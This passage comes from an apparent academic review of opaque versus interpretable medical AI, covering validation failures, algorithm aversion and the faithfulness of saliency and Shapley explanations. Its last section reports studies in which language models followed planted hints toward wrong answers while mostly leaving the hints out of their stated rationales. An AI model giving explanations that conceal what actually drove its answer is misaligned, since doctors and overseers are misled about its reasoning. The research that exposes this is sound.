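It is hard to tell which system the hospital has. Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators of reliability. The first is verification and validation, in which developers compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core of the model or an artefact of how developers built it. The third is the record of successful and failed uses, and the fourth is expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma stress expertise most, because doctors often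 have the final say in medicine.

They give no formula for combining these indicators and no threshold at which a system counts as reliable. In their later reply to critics, they say that the list is open-ended and that they did not mean to rank its items. A hospital could therefore accept the theory and still not know whether its dose calculator is reliable.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot serve the same purpose. They use "transparency" to mean a second algorithm that makes the first one understandable. A doctor who relies on the second algorithm needs a reason to believe that it describes the first one correctly, and the second may be just as opaque. Like Rudin's objections, this is a reason not to trust a post-hoc explanation without evidence that it is accurate, but it does not apply to a score such as 2HELPS2B, which needs no second algorithm. They respond to Rudin's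 proposal only by asking whether building interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of having AI at all.

Their position on transparency is not quite settled. They reject it as a sufficient basis for trust, but propose adding it to the indicators and at one point call it necessary.

Durán and Jongsma are clear that an algorithm's reliability does not justify acting on its prediction. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can accept the prediction and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma want doctors and patients to weigh the harms together. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box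 algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

In discussing blame, Durán and Jongsma compare an opaque model to an MRI scanner. Most doctors couldn't fully explain how the scanner works, but they understand and control it well enough to answer for how they use it. The comparison holds only if doctors also know when a model is likely to fail.

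### A tested model in a new hospital

Aspirin tablets contain the same substance in every hospital, but an image classifier's inputs change with the scanner, the staff and the patients, so a good result in one hospital may not hold in another.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well a network performed outside the institutions where it was trained. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Since a network could identify where an X-ray came from almost perfectly, it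 could use the source as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found the same problem in networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. Many of the positive and negative X-rays in the training data came from different sources, and the networks had learned to use text markers on the films and the way patients were positioned. The networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

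A sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, shows the risk of doing such testing late. Hundreds of hospitals already had the model when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 the company had reported. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, despite raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

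Epic's sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, not a deep network, and it was opaque mostly because Epic kept its details secret. According to STAT News, Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own data before using it. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues at Michigan found that the original model did little better than chance once they left out predictions made after doctors had recognised the sepsis. The model seems to have relied on signs that doctors were worried, such as the tests and drugs they had ordered.

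London can reply that testing exposed every one of these failures. Researchers tested the models at other hospitals or on other patients, which is what he asks for. His argument does not defend a company that sells a model based on its own figures. Durán and Jongsma also say that reliability varies between institutions. Their example is Watson for Oncology, a treatment adviser that was not equally reliable at the New York cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

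The reply is sound, but it weakens the comparison with drugs. A hospital can prescribe aspirin without repeating the aspirin trials, but it has to test an X-ray model on its own films, and again after it replaces the scanner. Many hospitals have neither the staff nor enough labelled cases to do this well. An interpretable model needs local testing too, but people can find some of its faults earlier by reading it. If a sepsis score gave points for an order of antibiotics, a doctor could see before the first alert that the score partly reflected her colleagues' existing suspicion of infection.

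### Knowing which output to doubt

Even a model that works well in the right hospital makes mistakes, and a doctor cannot tell from its average accuracy which recommendations are wrong. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who favours treatment X for a patient, while an opaque model with a better record than human doctors recommends treatment Y. If she keeps to X, she knowingly takes the option that is more likely to be wrong. If she switches to Y, she acts against her own judgement without learning where it went wrong, and can justify her decision only by the model's record.

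Some invented figures show how hard her position is. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the doctor is right 80% of the time and the model 90%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the model is:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

If a clinician had no other information, she would do best to follow the model whenever they disagreed, but she would then abandon a correct judgement in 31% of those cases.

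In another case, Lim and colleagues imagine a doctor using an interpretable model who finds that a recommendation rests partly on the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. She might equally have found that the model had made a rare mistake. They see being able to check a model's reasons as a real advantage, but one that hospitals must weigh against any loss of accuracy.

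Besides reasons, an estimate of how uncertain the model's outputs are could help her. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) take up Grote's suggestion and accept this uncertainty quantification as a further indicator of reliability, though all three agree that it is not enough on its own.

In the example, suppose the model marks 80% of its answers as firm and is right about 97% of them. It marks the other 20% as doubtful and is right about 62%. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. If the doctor is right 80% of the time in both groups, disagreements now look like this:

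| Model's answer | Chance that the model is right when they disagree | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 89% | Follow the model |
| Doubtful | 29% | Keep her own judgement |

The doctor now knows when to overrule the model, although she still can't see how it works. This is a strong answer to the objection if the marks are correct, but they come from the same model, so someone has to test them too. A network that has learned to recognise one hospital's scanner may assign high confidence to wrong readings of a whole series of films from other hospitals.

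Durán and Jongsma therefore also expect doctors, at a minimum, to be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure and to understand the input data and their quality, though they need not be programmers. This knowledge may be enough to alert a doctor to a problem when the input is a blurred X-ray. But if the model computes a risk from hundreds of laboratory values, she may notice nothing unusual and have to rely mostly on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.

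### Whether patients are owed reasons

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, object that an opaque model may recommend the right treatment and still leave the patient without a say in it. They assume for the sake of argument that AI systems will surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge. Doctors would then normally be obliged to follow them, as a general practitioner follows an expert who reads MRI scans. But patient-centred medicine asks doctor and patient to share information and deliberate together, so that the patient can make an informed choice. If nobody can understand the basis of a recommendation, Bjerring and Busch argue, the doctor cannot both follow it and practise patient-centred medicine.

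Better testing does not remove this conflict, because they already grant that the model is accurate. They leave open how to resolve it. One could restrict medicine to systems that people can understand, or relax the ideal of shared decisions to get better results.

Durán and Jongsma think that the objection blames opacity for a problem that has another cause. A system that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients live might recommend one that doesn't fit the values of a woman who cares more about avoiding suffering. This could also happen with an interpretable model. She needs a list of suitable treatments with their risks and side effects, and a doctor who discusses them with her. The doctor has to explain what each treatment would mean for her life, but not how the algorithm works.

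This works well for a choice between treatments whose effects doctors know from trials, but less well when the model's prediction is in dispute. If the system puts a patient's risk of relapse at 70%, she may reasonably ask what about her makes it so high. Knowing that the model is usually right helps her decide how much to trust the number, but doesn't answer her question. Gerdes argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can supply part of the explainability patients need to decide for themselves.

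Lim and colleagues think that proving a model accurate cannot settle some concerns, including informed consent. They note that other philosophers dispute the concern about consent, and they set it aside to focus on what doctors gain.

Members of the public have been less insistent on reasons than the philosophers who speak up for them. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each brought together 18 people, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days hearing experts and debating. They then voted on which of three automated systems an organisation should choose:

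- System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than human experts.
- System B matched the experts and gave a partial explanation.
- System C was more accurate than the experts and gave no explanation.

The jurors voted on four uses, two of them medical.

| Use | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
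| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors spoke of saving lives and not wasting kidneys. Many felt that patients mainly needed to know they had a match, and that the reason for it mattered less. Jurors gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice, partly because people could use them to improve their prospects and partly because the jurors expected more bias in the data.

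The design probably favoured accuracy somewhat. The organisers assumed that accuracy and explanation conflict, and they chose accuracy levels that made the choices clear rather than using figures from real systems. The witnesses in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those in the other cases were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters. The sample was also small, with only thirty-six jurors.

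Larger surveys have had similar results. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people. Representative samples in the United States and Britain rated interpretability at about 3.7 out of 5 on average, across uses from parole decisions to sorting photographs, even when they were told to assume that the AI was accurate. Their ratings were higher when the stakes were higher. But when participants had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they put accuracy first, most clearly when stakes were high and resources scarce.

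Most people want reasons but would not accept a worse diagnosis to get them. That counts against a general rule that medical AI must always provide explanations, even if that makes it less accurate. It does not settle what a doctor owes a particular patient, because a majority cannot waive another person's claim to an explanation. Even in the stroke case, 10 of the 36 jurors thought it very or fairly important for the individual to receive one. A doctor can ask her patient whether he wants an explanation, but if the hospital has bought only an opaque model, she may have little to offer him if he does.

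## The case for judging a model by what clinicians do with it

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in their 2022 article that a diagnosis does not help a patient until a clinician acts on it. They are replying to London, who would choose the model that does best in tests. Clinicians may ignore a correct output, misread it or accept a wrong one, and Hatherley and colleagues think opacity makes some of these responses more likely. A less accurate model that clinicians understand could therefore do patients more good than a more accurate one they do not understand.

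Medical AI can be treated as a sociotechnical system, meaning the model together with the people and institutions around it. Its results depend on how clinicians respond to it, what insurers pay for and how courts assign liability. People also reason badly with probabilities and draw broad conclusions from small samples, so a well-calibrated risk estimate may still lead to a poor decision.

Hatherley and colleagues agree that opaque models could bring medicine substantial benefits, and that the risks may eventually be low enough to justify using them. But they oppose a general rule of preferring the more accurate model. They turn London's phrase against this rule, suggesting that it too may be a "lethal prejudice".

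### Two reasons to respect clinicians' preferences

Some clinicians may prefer an interpretable model even if it is less accurate. Hatherley and colleagues make two claims about this preference, and either could be true without the other.

One claim is that opaque systems help nobody if clinicians refuse to use them, so designers have a reason to build interpretable ones. This holds even if the clinicians' preference is a prejudice. Suppose doctors are right about 80% of patients on their own, 90% with an opaque model and 87% with an interpretable one. They consult the opaque model for half of their patients and the interpretable one for nine in ten. Across all patients, they are then right 85% of the time if the hospital buys the opaque model and 86.3% if it buys the interpretable one.

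But doctors' preferences can change. If training would persuade them to use the opaque model for everyone, the hospital would reach 90%, and a designer who had given in to their prejudice would have deprived patients of that gain. The claim also does not apply to a hospital whose doctors already use opaque tools readily.

The other claim is that the preference may be justified because clinicians may make better decisions with a model they understand. This answers London more directly, since better decisions would be the kind of offsetting benefit he asks for. It is also harder to show, because it depends on what clinicians do when the model is right and when it is wrong.

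### The argument in numbers

A simple formula shows what the claim requires:

team accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Here a is the model's accuracy, r is the chance that the clinician ends up right when the model is right, and w is the chance that she ends up right when the model is wrong. A clinician who always followed the model would have an r of 1 and a w of 0, so the team would be as accurate as the model.

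All the figures in this table are invented.

| Team | a | r | w | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 85.8% |
| Interpretable model, doctors decide better | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 89.2% |
| Interpretable model, doctors decide as before | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 83.9% |
| Interpretable model, doctors more sceptical | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 84.8% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the opaque model is correct for 900, and doctors using it keep about 828 of those correct answers. They also correct 30 of its 100 errors, so they are right for about 858 patients in total. The interpretable model is correct for only 870 patients, but doctors keep about 827 of those answers and correct 65 of its 130 errors, for a total of about 892. Hatherley and colleagues' argument therefore holds in this example, even though the interpretable model is three percentage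 points less accurate.

If doctors behave as they did with the opaque model, the interpretable model's lower accuracy reduces the team's accuracy by nearly two percentage points. To break even with r still at 0.92, w would have to rise from 0.30 to about 0.44, which means doctors would have to catch errors nearly 1.5 times as often.

A small change in r matters more than an equal change in w. The interpretable model is right 87% of the time and wrong 13%, so one point of r affects almost seven times as many patients as one point of w. With w still at 0.30, an r of about 0.94 would be enough to break even. In the last row, the doctors catch half of the model's errors but are also more suspicious of its correct outputs, and the resulting small fall in r makes the team perform worse than it does with the opaque model.

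So the argument depends on an empirical premise about how doctors behave, and different figures could equally support London's view. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that the less accurate model will do better in some cases. Identifying those cases requires measuring r and w for real clinicians using both kinds of model.

### What pathologists wanted to know

Hatherley and colleagues argue that accuracy is not always a clinician's main concern, and cite *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) as evidence. *Hello AI* describes interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they were shown a deep neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. Some thought the AI should be as accurate as possible. Others thought it only had to point out suspicious regions, since the pathologist would examine them anyway. One said that for this purpose "it doesn't have to be very accurate".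 Hatherley and colleagues infer that such users may care more about why the model marked a region than about its overall accuracy.

The remark does not quite support that. A pathologist who examines every region the model marks may need neither high accuracy from the model nor an explanation of its output, because she can check the tissue herself.

The study's main finding was that the pathologists wanted general facts about the network at the outset, such as its known strengths and limitations and what its designers had optimised it for, far more than the reasoning behind a single prediction. They compared this with what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion. If a pathologist knows that a colleague calls borderline tissue cancerous more readily than she does, she can allow for that without hearing his reasons each time.

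A company can disclose facts of this kind about an opaque model, so the study supports transparency more than interpretability. In a follow-up, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) developed training materials for people about to use a medical AI assistant. Their paper, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, reports that the materials affected how pathologists worked with the assistant. Some of the better decisions that Hatherley and colleagues hope for might therefore be possible without changing the model.

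### Algorithm aversion

Hatherley and colleagues take their evidence about behaviour from research on algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Aversion lowers r in the formula. They say it is most common among experts in the field, people who have seen the algorithm make mistakes, and users who perceive the algorithm as opaque.

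The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In one of its five studies, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and forecast how well business students would do. One group first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results, a second made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Each person then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

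The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it. Seeing their own, larger errors did less to put them off their own judgement. The result was similar when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

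Unrealistic expectations may explain part of this. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6.

The participants were students and other volunteers, not clinicians. More importantly, Dietvorst and colleagues did not vary how opaque the model was. They write that transparency might make people more comfortable with an algorithm, or might put them off by making it obvious that the algorithm will err. A doctor who saw on Caruana's graph that asthma appeared to protect patients might repair the model or stop using it.

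*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) deals more directly with opacity. The study compared how well computers and people could predict which jokes a person would find funny. Computer recommendations beat those of strangers, friends and family, yet people were averse to relying on them. Yeomans's team concluded that accuracy is not enough and that algorithms "also need to be understood". Hatherley and colleagues rely on this work for the link between aversion and opacity, but findings about choosing jokes may not apply to medical tasks such as reading a biopsy.

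Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether an interpretable model reduces aversion. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. The model was a generalised additive model, the type that Caruana used for pneumonia, and half of the participants saw its curves. Among the 180 who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the curves chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who had not. This difference could easily be due to chance.

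Control made a bigger difference. When people could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not adjust them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had already found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A designer who wants doctors to adopt a system might therefore do better to give them control than to make the model readable. Doctors who use clinical decision support usually have that control already, because they can depart from the advice.

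The bicycle study does not refute Hatherley and colleagues. Participants who saw the curves made slightly smaller errors on average, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect of that size reliably. Bohlen and colleagues showed the curves only once and did not check whether participants studied them. They also suggest that transparency may matter more in harder fields, such as medicine.

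Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They point out that other researchers have cited Dietvorst's paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err. Clinicians may still be more reluctant than the public to use algorithms, since *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports, citing earlier research, that aversion is often stronger among experts.

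*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) uses the term "algorithm discretion" rather than "algorithm aversion" because people sometimes reject advice for good reasons and also follow algorithms too readily. Following too readily lowers w, and research on aversion provides little evidence about that effect. In the invented example, half of the interpretable model's advantage from better decisions comes from the rise in w. Testing that part of the argument requires trials in which clinicians receive wrong advice.

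### Why the clinician decides at all

In this example, the opaque model alone is right for 90% of patients, more than either team. For every 1,000 patients, doctors fix 30 of its errors but change 72 of its correct answers to wrong ones. If all that matters is how many patients get the right answer, the hospital should use the opaque model without the doctor. The interpretable team would match the opaque model alone only if its doctors corrected about 57% of their model's errors instead of 50%.

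Hatherley and colleagues assume that clinicians will interpret the model's output and make the decision. This is realistic, since *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) describes the clinician as the final decision maker in most settings where such systems are used. But anyone who prefers an interpretable model because doctors decide better with it also has to explain why doctors should make the decision.

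One answer is accountability. In a panel discussion in the trade magazine The Pathologist, a speaker said that the pathologist "remains responsible for interpreting the case and making the final diagnosis". A harmed patient can ask the pathologist what happened and complain about her, but cannot do either with a network.

That is a good reason for someone to answer for each diagnosis, but it does not show that a doctor should overrule the model as often as she does. She could also take responsibility for following a system she had good grounds to trust, and if she overrules it and is wrong, she has to answer for that too. An interpretable model makes it easier for her to take responsibility, because she can tell the patient which findings led to the result and why she agreed with it.

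Doctors may also be needed for unusual cases. The 90% figure is an average over patients like those in the test, and a case involving a rare disease or a new scanner can fall well outside that group. HealthITAnalytics quotes Rajiv Dhir, a pathologist who helped develop a prostate cancer algorithm, as saying that "humans are good at recognizing anomalies".

Even a few such cases could change the result. Suppose that 3 patients in 100 are unlike any in the training data, and that the opaque model is right for 40% of them while doctors with the interpretable model are right for 75%. If the earlier figures hold for the other 97, the opaque model's overall accuracy is 88.5% and the interpretable team's is 88.7%. The team's slight lead depends on the doctors recognising the unusual cases. A hospital that could identify these cases automatically might send only those to a doctor and let the opaque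 model decide the rest.

Doctors also know facts that the model never receives. An X-ray network processes the film, but not the patient's remark that he choked on his food the night before. Dhir describes machines as "detached from the whole story". Developers can add more inputs, but some facts come up only in conversation or at the bedside.

To use such a fact well, the doctor has to know whether the model's estimate already reflects it. Suppose an opaque model gives a pneumonia patient a 20% risk of death, and the doctor knows that the patient takes a drug that suppresses the immune system. She should probably raise the figure if the model did not have this information, but if it did, raising the figure would count the drug twice. She could check a published list of inputs to see whether the model had the information. An interpretable model would also show her how much the drug had added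 to the estimated risk.

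## The case for explaining opaque models after the fact

When a doctor wonders whether an opaque model has already accounted for her patient's drugs, the hospital can keep the model and add a method that estimates how much the drugs contributed to the patient's predicted risk. Amann and colleagues defend this approach. They accept that modern neural networks may be more accurate for some tasks, and they want developers to supply explanations with them.

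### What an explanation could add

Their medical argument concerns the mistakes that a well-tested model still makes. Some are random and come from noise in the data, while others are systematic and affect patients who differ from those in the training data.

Amann and colleagues compare an opaque model to a laboratory test. Doctors know the general chemistry behind a blood test, but they cannot explain why one patient's sample gave a particular result. A ranking of the most important inputs across all patients gives doctors a similar general understanding of a model. A list of the inputs that mattered for one patient goes further than most laboratory tests by helping to explain an individual result. If the list shows that a high risk score rests mainly on a potassium value, and the doctor knows that the sample was damaged, she has a reason to discount the score.

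They expect this to work mostly for systematic errors. A random error will probably go unnoticed if the doctor agrees with the model.

They also concede that an interpretable model's own explanation is more accurate than any that an added method can give. But they think Rudin underrates approximate explanations. Her example was an explanation that is wrong for one patient in ten. A defender can reply that without it, an opaque model would have no explanation at all, and that a doctor who knows the error rate can treat the explanation as a fallible clue. Amann and colleagues add the moral argument that a developer who leaves out available methods for reducing opacity makes it harder for doctors to notice when a patient has been misclassified.

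The position is still popular. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* presents explainability as a central response to the black-box problem, and Qi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, list it among the emerging ways to overcome barriers to clinical use. Its usefulness depends on what the explanation methods compute.

### Saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values

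A basic saliency map shows how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For pixel i this is the gradient of the score:

importance of pixel i = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

Here S is the score for a diagnosis and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. If a model computed S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the two pixels would have importances of 3 and 0.5, and these numbers would describe the model completely. In a deep network, the gradient is different for every image and is accurate only for tiny changes in brightness. When the network is almost certain, tiny changes barely move the score, so the map may be faint where the evidence is strongest.

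Several variants are meant to improve on this. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients over a series of images running from a blank one to the actual film. Grad-CAM uses one of the network's last layers and marks broad regions instead of single pixels. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which gives crisp pictures. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* points out that saliency maps do not distinguish a pixel that supports a diagnosis from one that contradicts it.

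LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, can explain an opaque model's predictions without access to its inner workings. For one patient, it generates many slightly altered versions of the data and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the predictions, giving the most influence to versions close to the patient's real data, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

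LIME's explanation depends on how far from the patient's own values it samples. Suppose that a model's predicted risk jumps when lactate, an acid that builds up in the blood of very ill patients, passes 4 mmol per litre, but does not otherwise change with lactate. For a patient at 3.5, LIME will give lactate no importance if it samples only values between 3.2 and 3.8, and a great deal if it samples values up to 6. Both explanations describe the model correctly over the range sampled.

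Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In a medical model the players are the patient's features, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's risk and the average risk. Take an invented model that predicts death from sepsis using lactate and blood pressure:

| What the model knows about the patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
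| Lactate only | 18% |
| Blood pressure only | 14% |
| Both | 30% |

The two features together add 20 points. If the model learns the lactate first, lactate adds 8 points (from 10% to 18%). If it learns the blood pressure first, lactate adds 16 (from 14% to 30%). The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

lactate = ½ × (8 + 16) = 12 points

blood pressure = ½ × (4 + 12) = 8 points

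The values always add up to the total, here 20 points, so they are easy to show as a bar chart. With more features, the method averages over every order in which the features could be added. The pneumonia model in Caruana's paper had 46 features, which can form about 70 trillion combinations, so software such as SHAP estimates the values instead of calculating them in full. Most models also cannot run with a feature missing, so the software fills the gap with data from other patients, and some of the resulting combinations may never occur in a real person.

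The bar chart doesn't show how the two factors interact. In the example, high lactate and low blood pressure together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits this extra risk equally between them. Suppose a second model predicts 22% from lactate alone, 18% from blood pressure alone and 30% from both. Its Shapley values are also 12 and 8, so the doctor would see the same chart for both models. But if she distrusted the blood pressure reading and left it out, the predicted risk would fall to 18% in the first model and 22% in the second.

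The 12 points also do not mean that lowering the lactate would lower the risk by 12 points. Amann and colleagues hope that explainable systems will help patients by simulating the effects of different treatments or habits. A Shapley value alone cannot support such simulations, for the same reason that Caruana's readmission model did not justify stopping cancer drugs.

### Testing whether a map depends on the model

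Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by altering the model or its inputs and observing the effect. The best-known tests of this kind are in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018).

In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network on them. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones. In both tests, a faithful map should change greatly. If a map stayed the same after a network was retrained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

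The team ran the tests on everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Basic gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

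Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for and against the label in the integrated gradients map, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several more layers had been randomised. Anyone judging the map by eye could have mistaken it for a sensible explanation of a working model.

These tests can expose a bad method, but passing them shows only that the map depends on the model in some way. The results also depend partly on how researchers set up the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that guided backpropagation passed a later version that used images with several objects or parts of objects. It also cites work that found common measures of faithfulness to be unreliable.

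### Saliency maps on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect collapsed lungs and pneumonia and produced maps with eight saliency methods. They scored how well each map matched the area experts had marked as diseased. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a map covers the diseased pixels and little else.

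| Source of the marked area | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| One average map, identical for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average map shows where the disease usually is. It contains no information about the individual patient, but only one of the eight methods was significantly better. That method, XRAI, failed the team's randomisation test on both sets of films, so its maps did not depend enough on what the network had learned.

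Five methods failed that test for collapsed lungs and two for pneumonia. Guided backpropagation passed for both conditions, contrary to what Adebayo had found earlier. This study, which Adebayo also co-wrote, used a different pass mark. A map passed if randomising the network changed it at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would have.

Arun and colleagues also trained the same network twice from different random starting points. For collapsed lungs, the two sets of maps had a similarity between 0.18 and 0.64, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. Networks trained to outline the collapse reached 0.98. This is weaker evidence against the maps, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different parts of an X-ray, and faithful maps would then differ.

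*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, and three others outlined the same findings to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven. Its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's, and it was 29.4% worse at placing the single most important point inside them. It did worst on lung lesions, and generally did worse on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For two of the ten findings, it overlapped with the reference better than the second group did.

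The network recognised devices such as tubes and pacemakers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969. Yet the most important point on the map lay on the device in only 36% of cases. Either the map failed to show what the network had used, or the network recognised devices from something else in the film. Saporta and colleagues say these two explanations are difficult to tell apart, and the same problem affects Arun's comparison with expert outlines. If a network detects collapsed lungs by the drain that doctors insert to treat them, a faithful map will mark the drain and match the experts' outlines poorly.

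More recent results are also discouraging. For *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. He judged that 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion and that none pointed to the lesion's core. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026), surgeons rated saliency maps the least effective of the explanations they saw. A hospital that wants to locate disease should follow Arun's advice and buy a model trained to do so.

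### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can produce an explanation without an added method, but that explanation is another output of the same network. Researchers cannot tell from the text whether the stated reasons influenced the answer, so they change the question and check whether the answer and the explanation change too.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In one experiment, a hint added to the question named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time.

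This is strong evidence of unfaithfulness because the experimenters knew what had changed the answer. It may be reasonable for a model to use a line that names the correct answer, but a faithful rationale would then cite that line. In a hospital, the hint could be a referral letter that suggests a pulmonary embolism. If the letter leads the model to that diagnosis but the rationale lists only clinical findings, the doctor will mistake the answer for an independent second opinion.

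A subtler cue rarely misled the models. When the correct answer to all three worked examples was option B, they wrongly chose B on the next question in 1% to 2% of cases. Afolabi and colleagues also cite MedOmni-45°, a 2025 benchmark by Ji and colleagues that tested seven kinds of hint. No model combined high accuracy with both resisting the hints and acknowledging them.

Another kind of test removes the evidence that a model cites. In Afolabi's version, the model had to quote a passage from the question in each step of its rationale. The team then blanked out one passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

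Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models with 150 questions. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed a genetic syndrome and cited five concepts. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial features did not. Across all models and questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. This happened less often for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%).

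The rationales may be better than these figures indicate. Suppose a hospital admits anyone who scores 3 or more on CURB65. If a patient has all five findings, removing any one leaves a score of 4, so the advice does not change. This test would count none of the findings as necessary, although all five contributed to the score. Easy questions often contain several clues that are each sufficient, and Bolla and colleagues did find lower values on easy questions. Chance can also raise the values, since a model whose answers vary between runs may give a different answer whatever the team removes. The models whose answers varied most had higher values.

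Bolla's team counted "DiGeorge syndrome" as a necessary concept in the newborn's case, but the printed case does not contain that phrase, so it is unclear what they removed. Some values in the paper's text also differ from those in its tables. A better test would measure changes in the probability of each answer and remove several clues together, as in the calculation of Shapley values.

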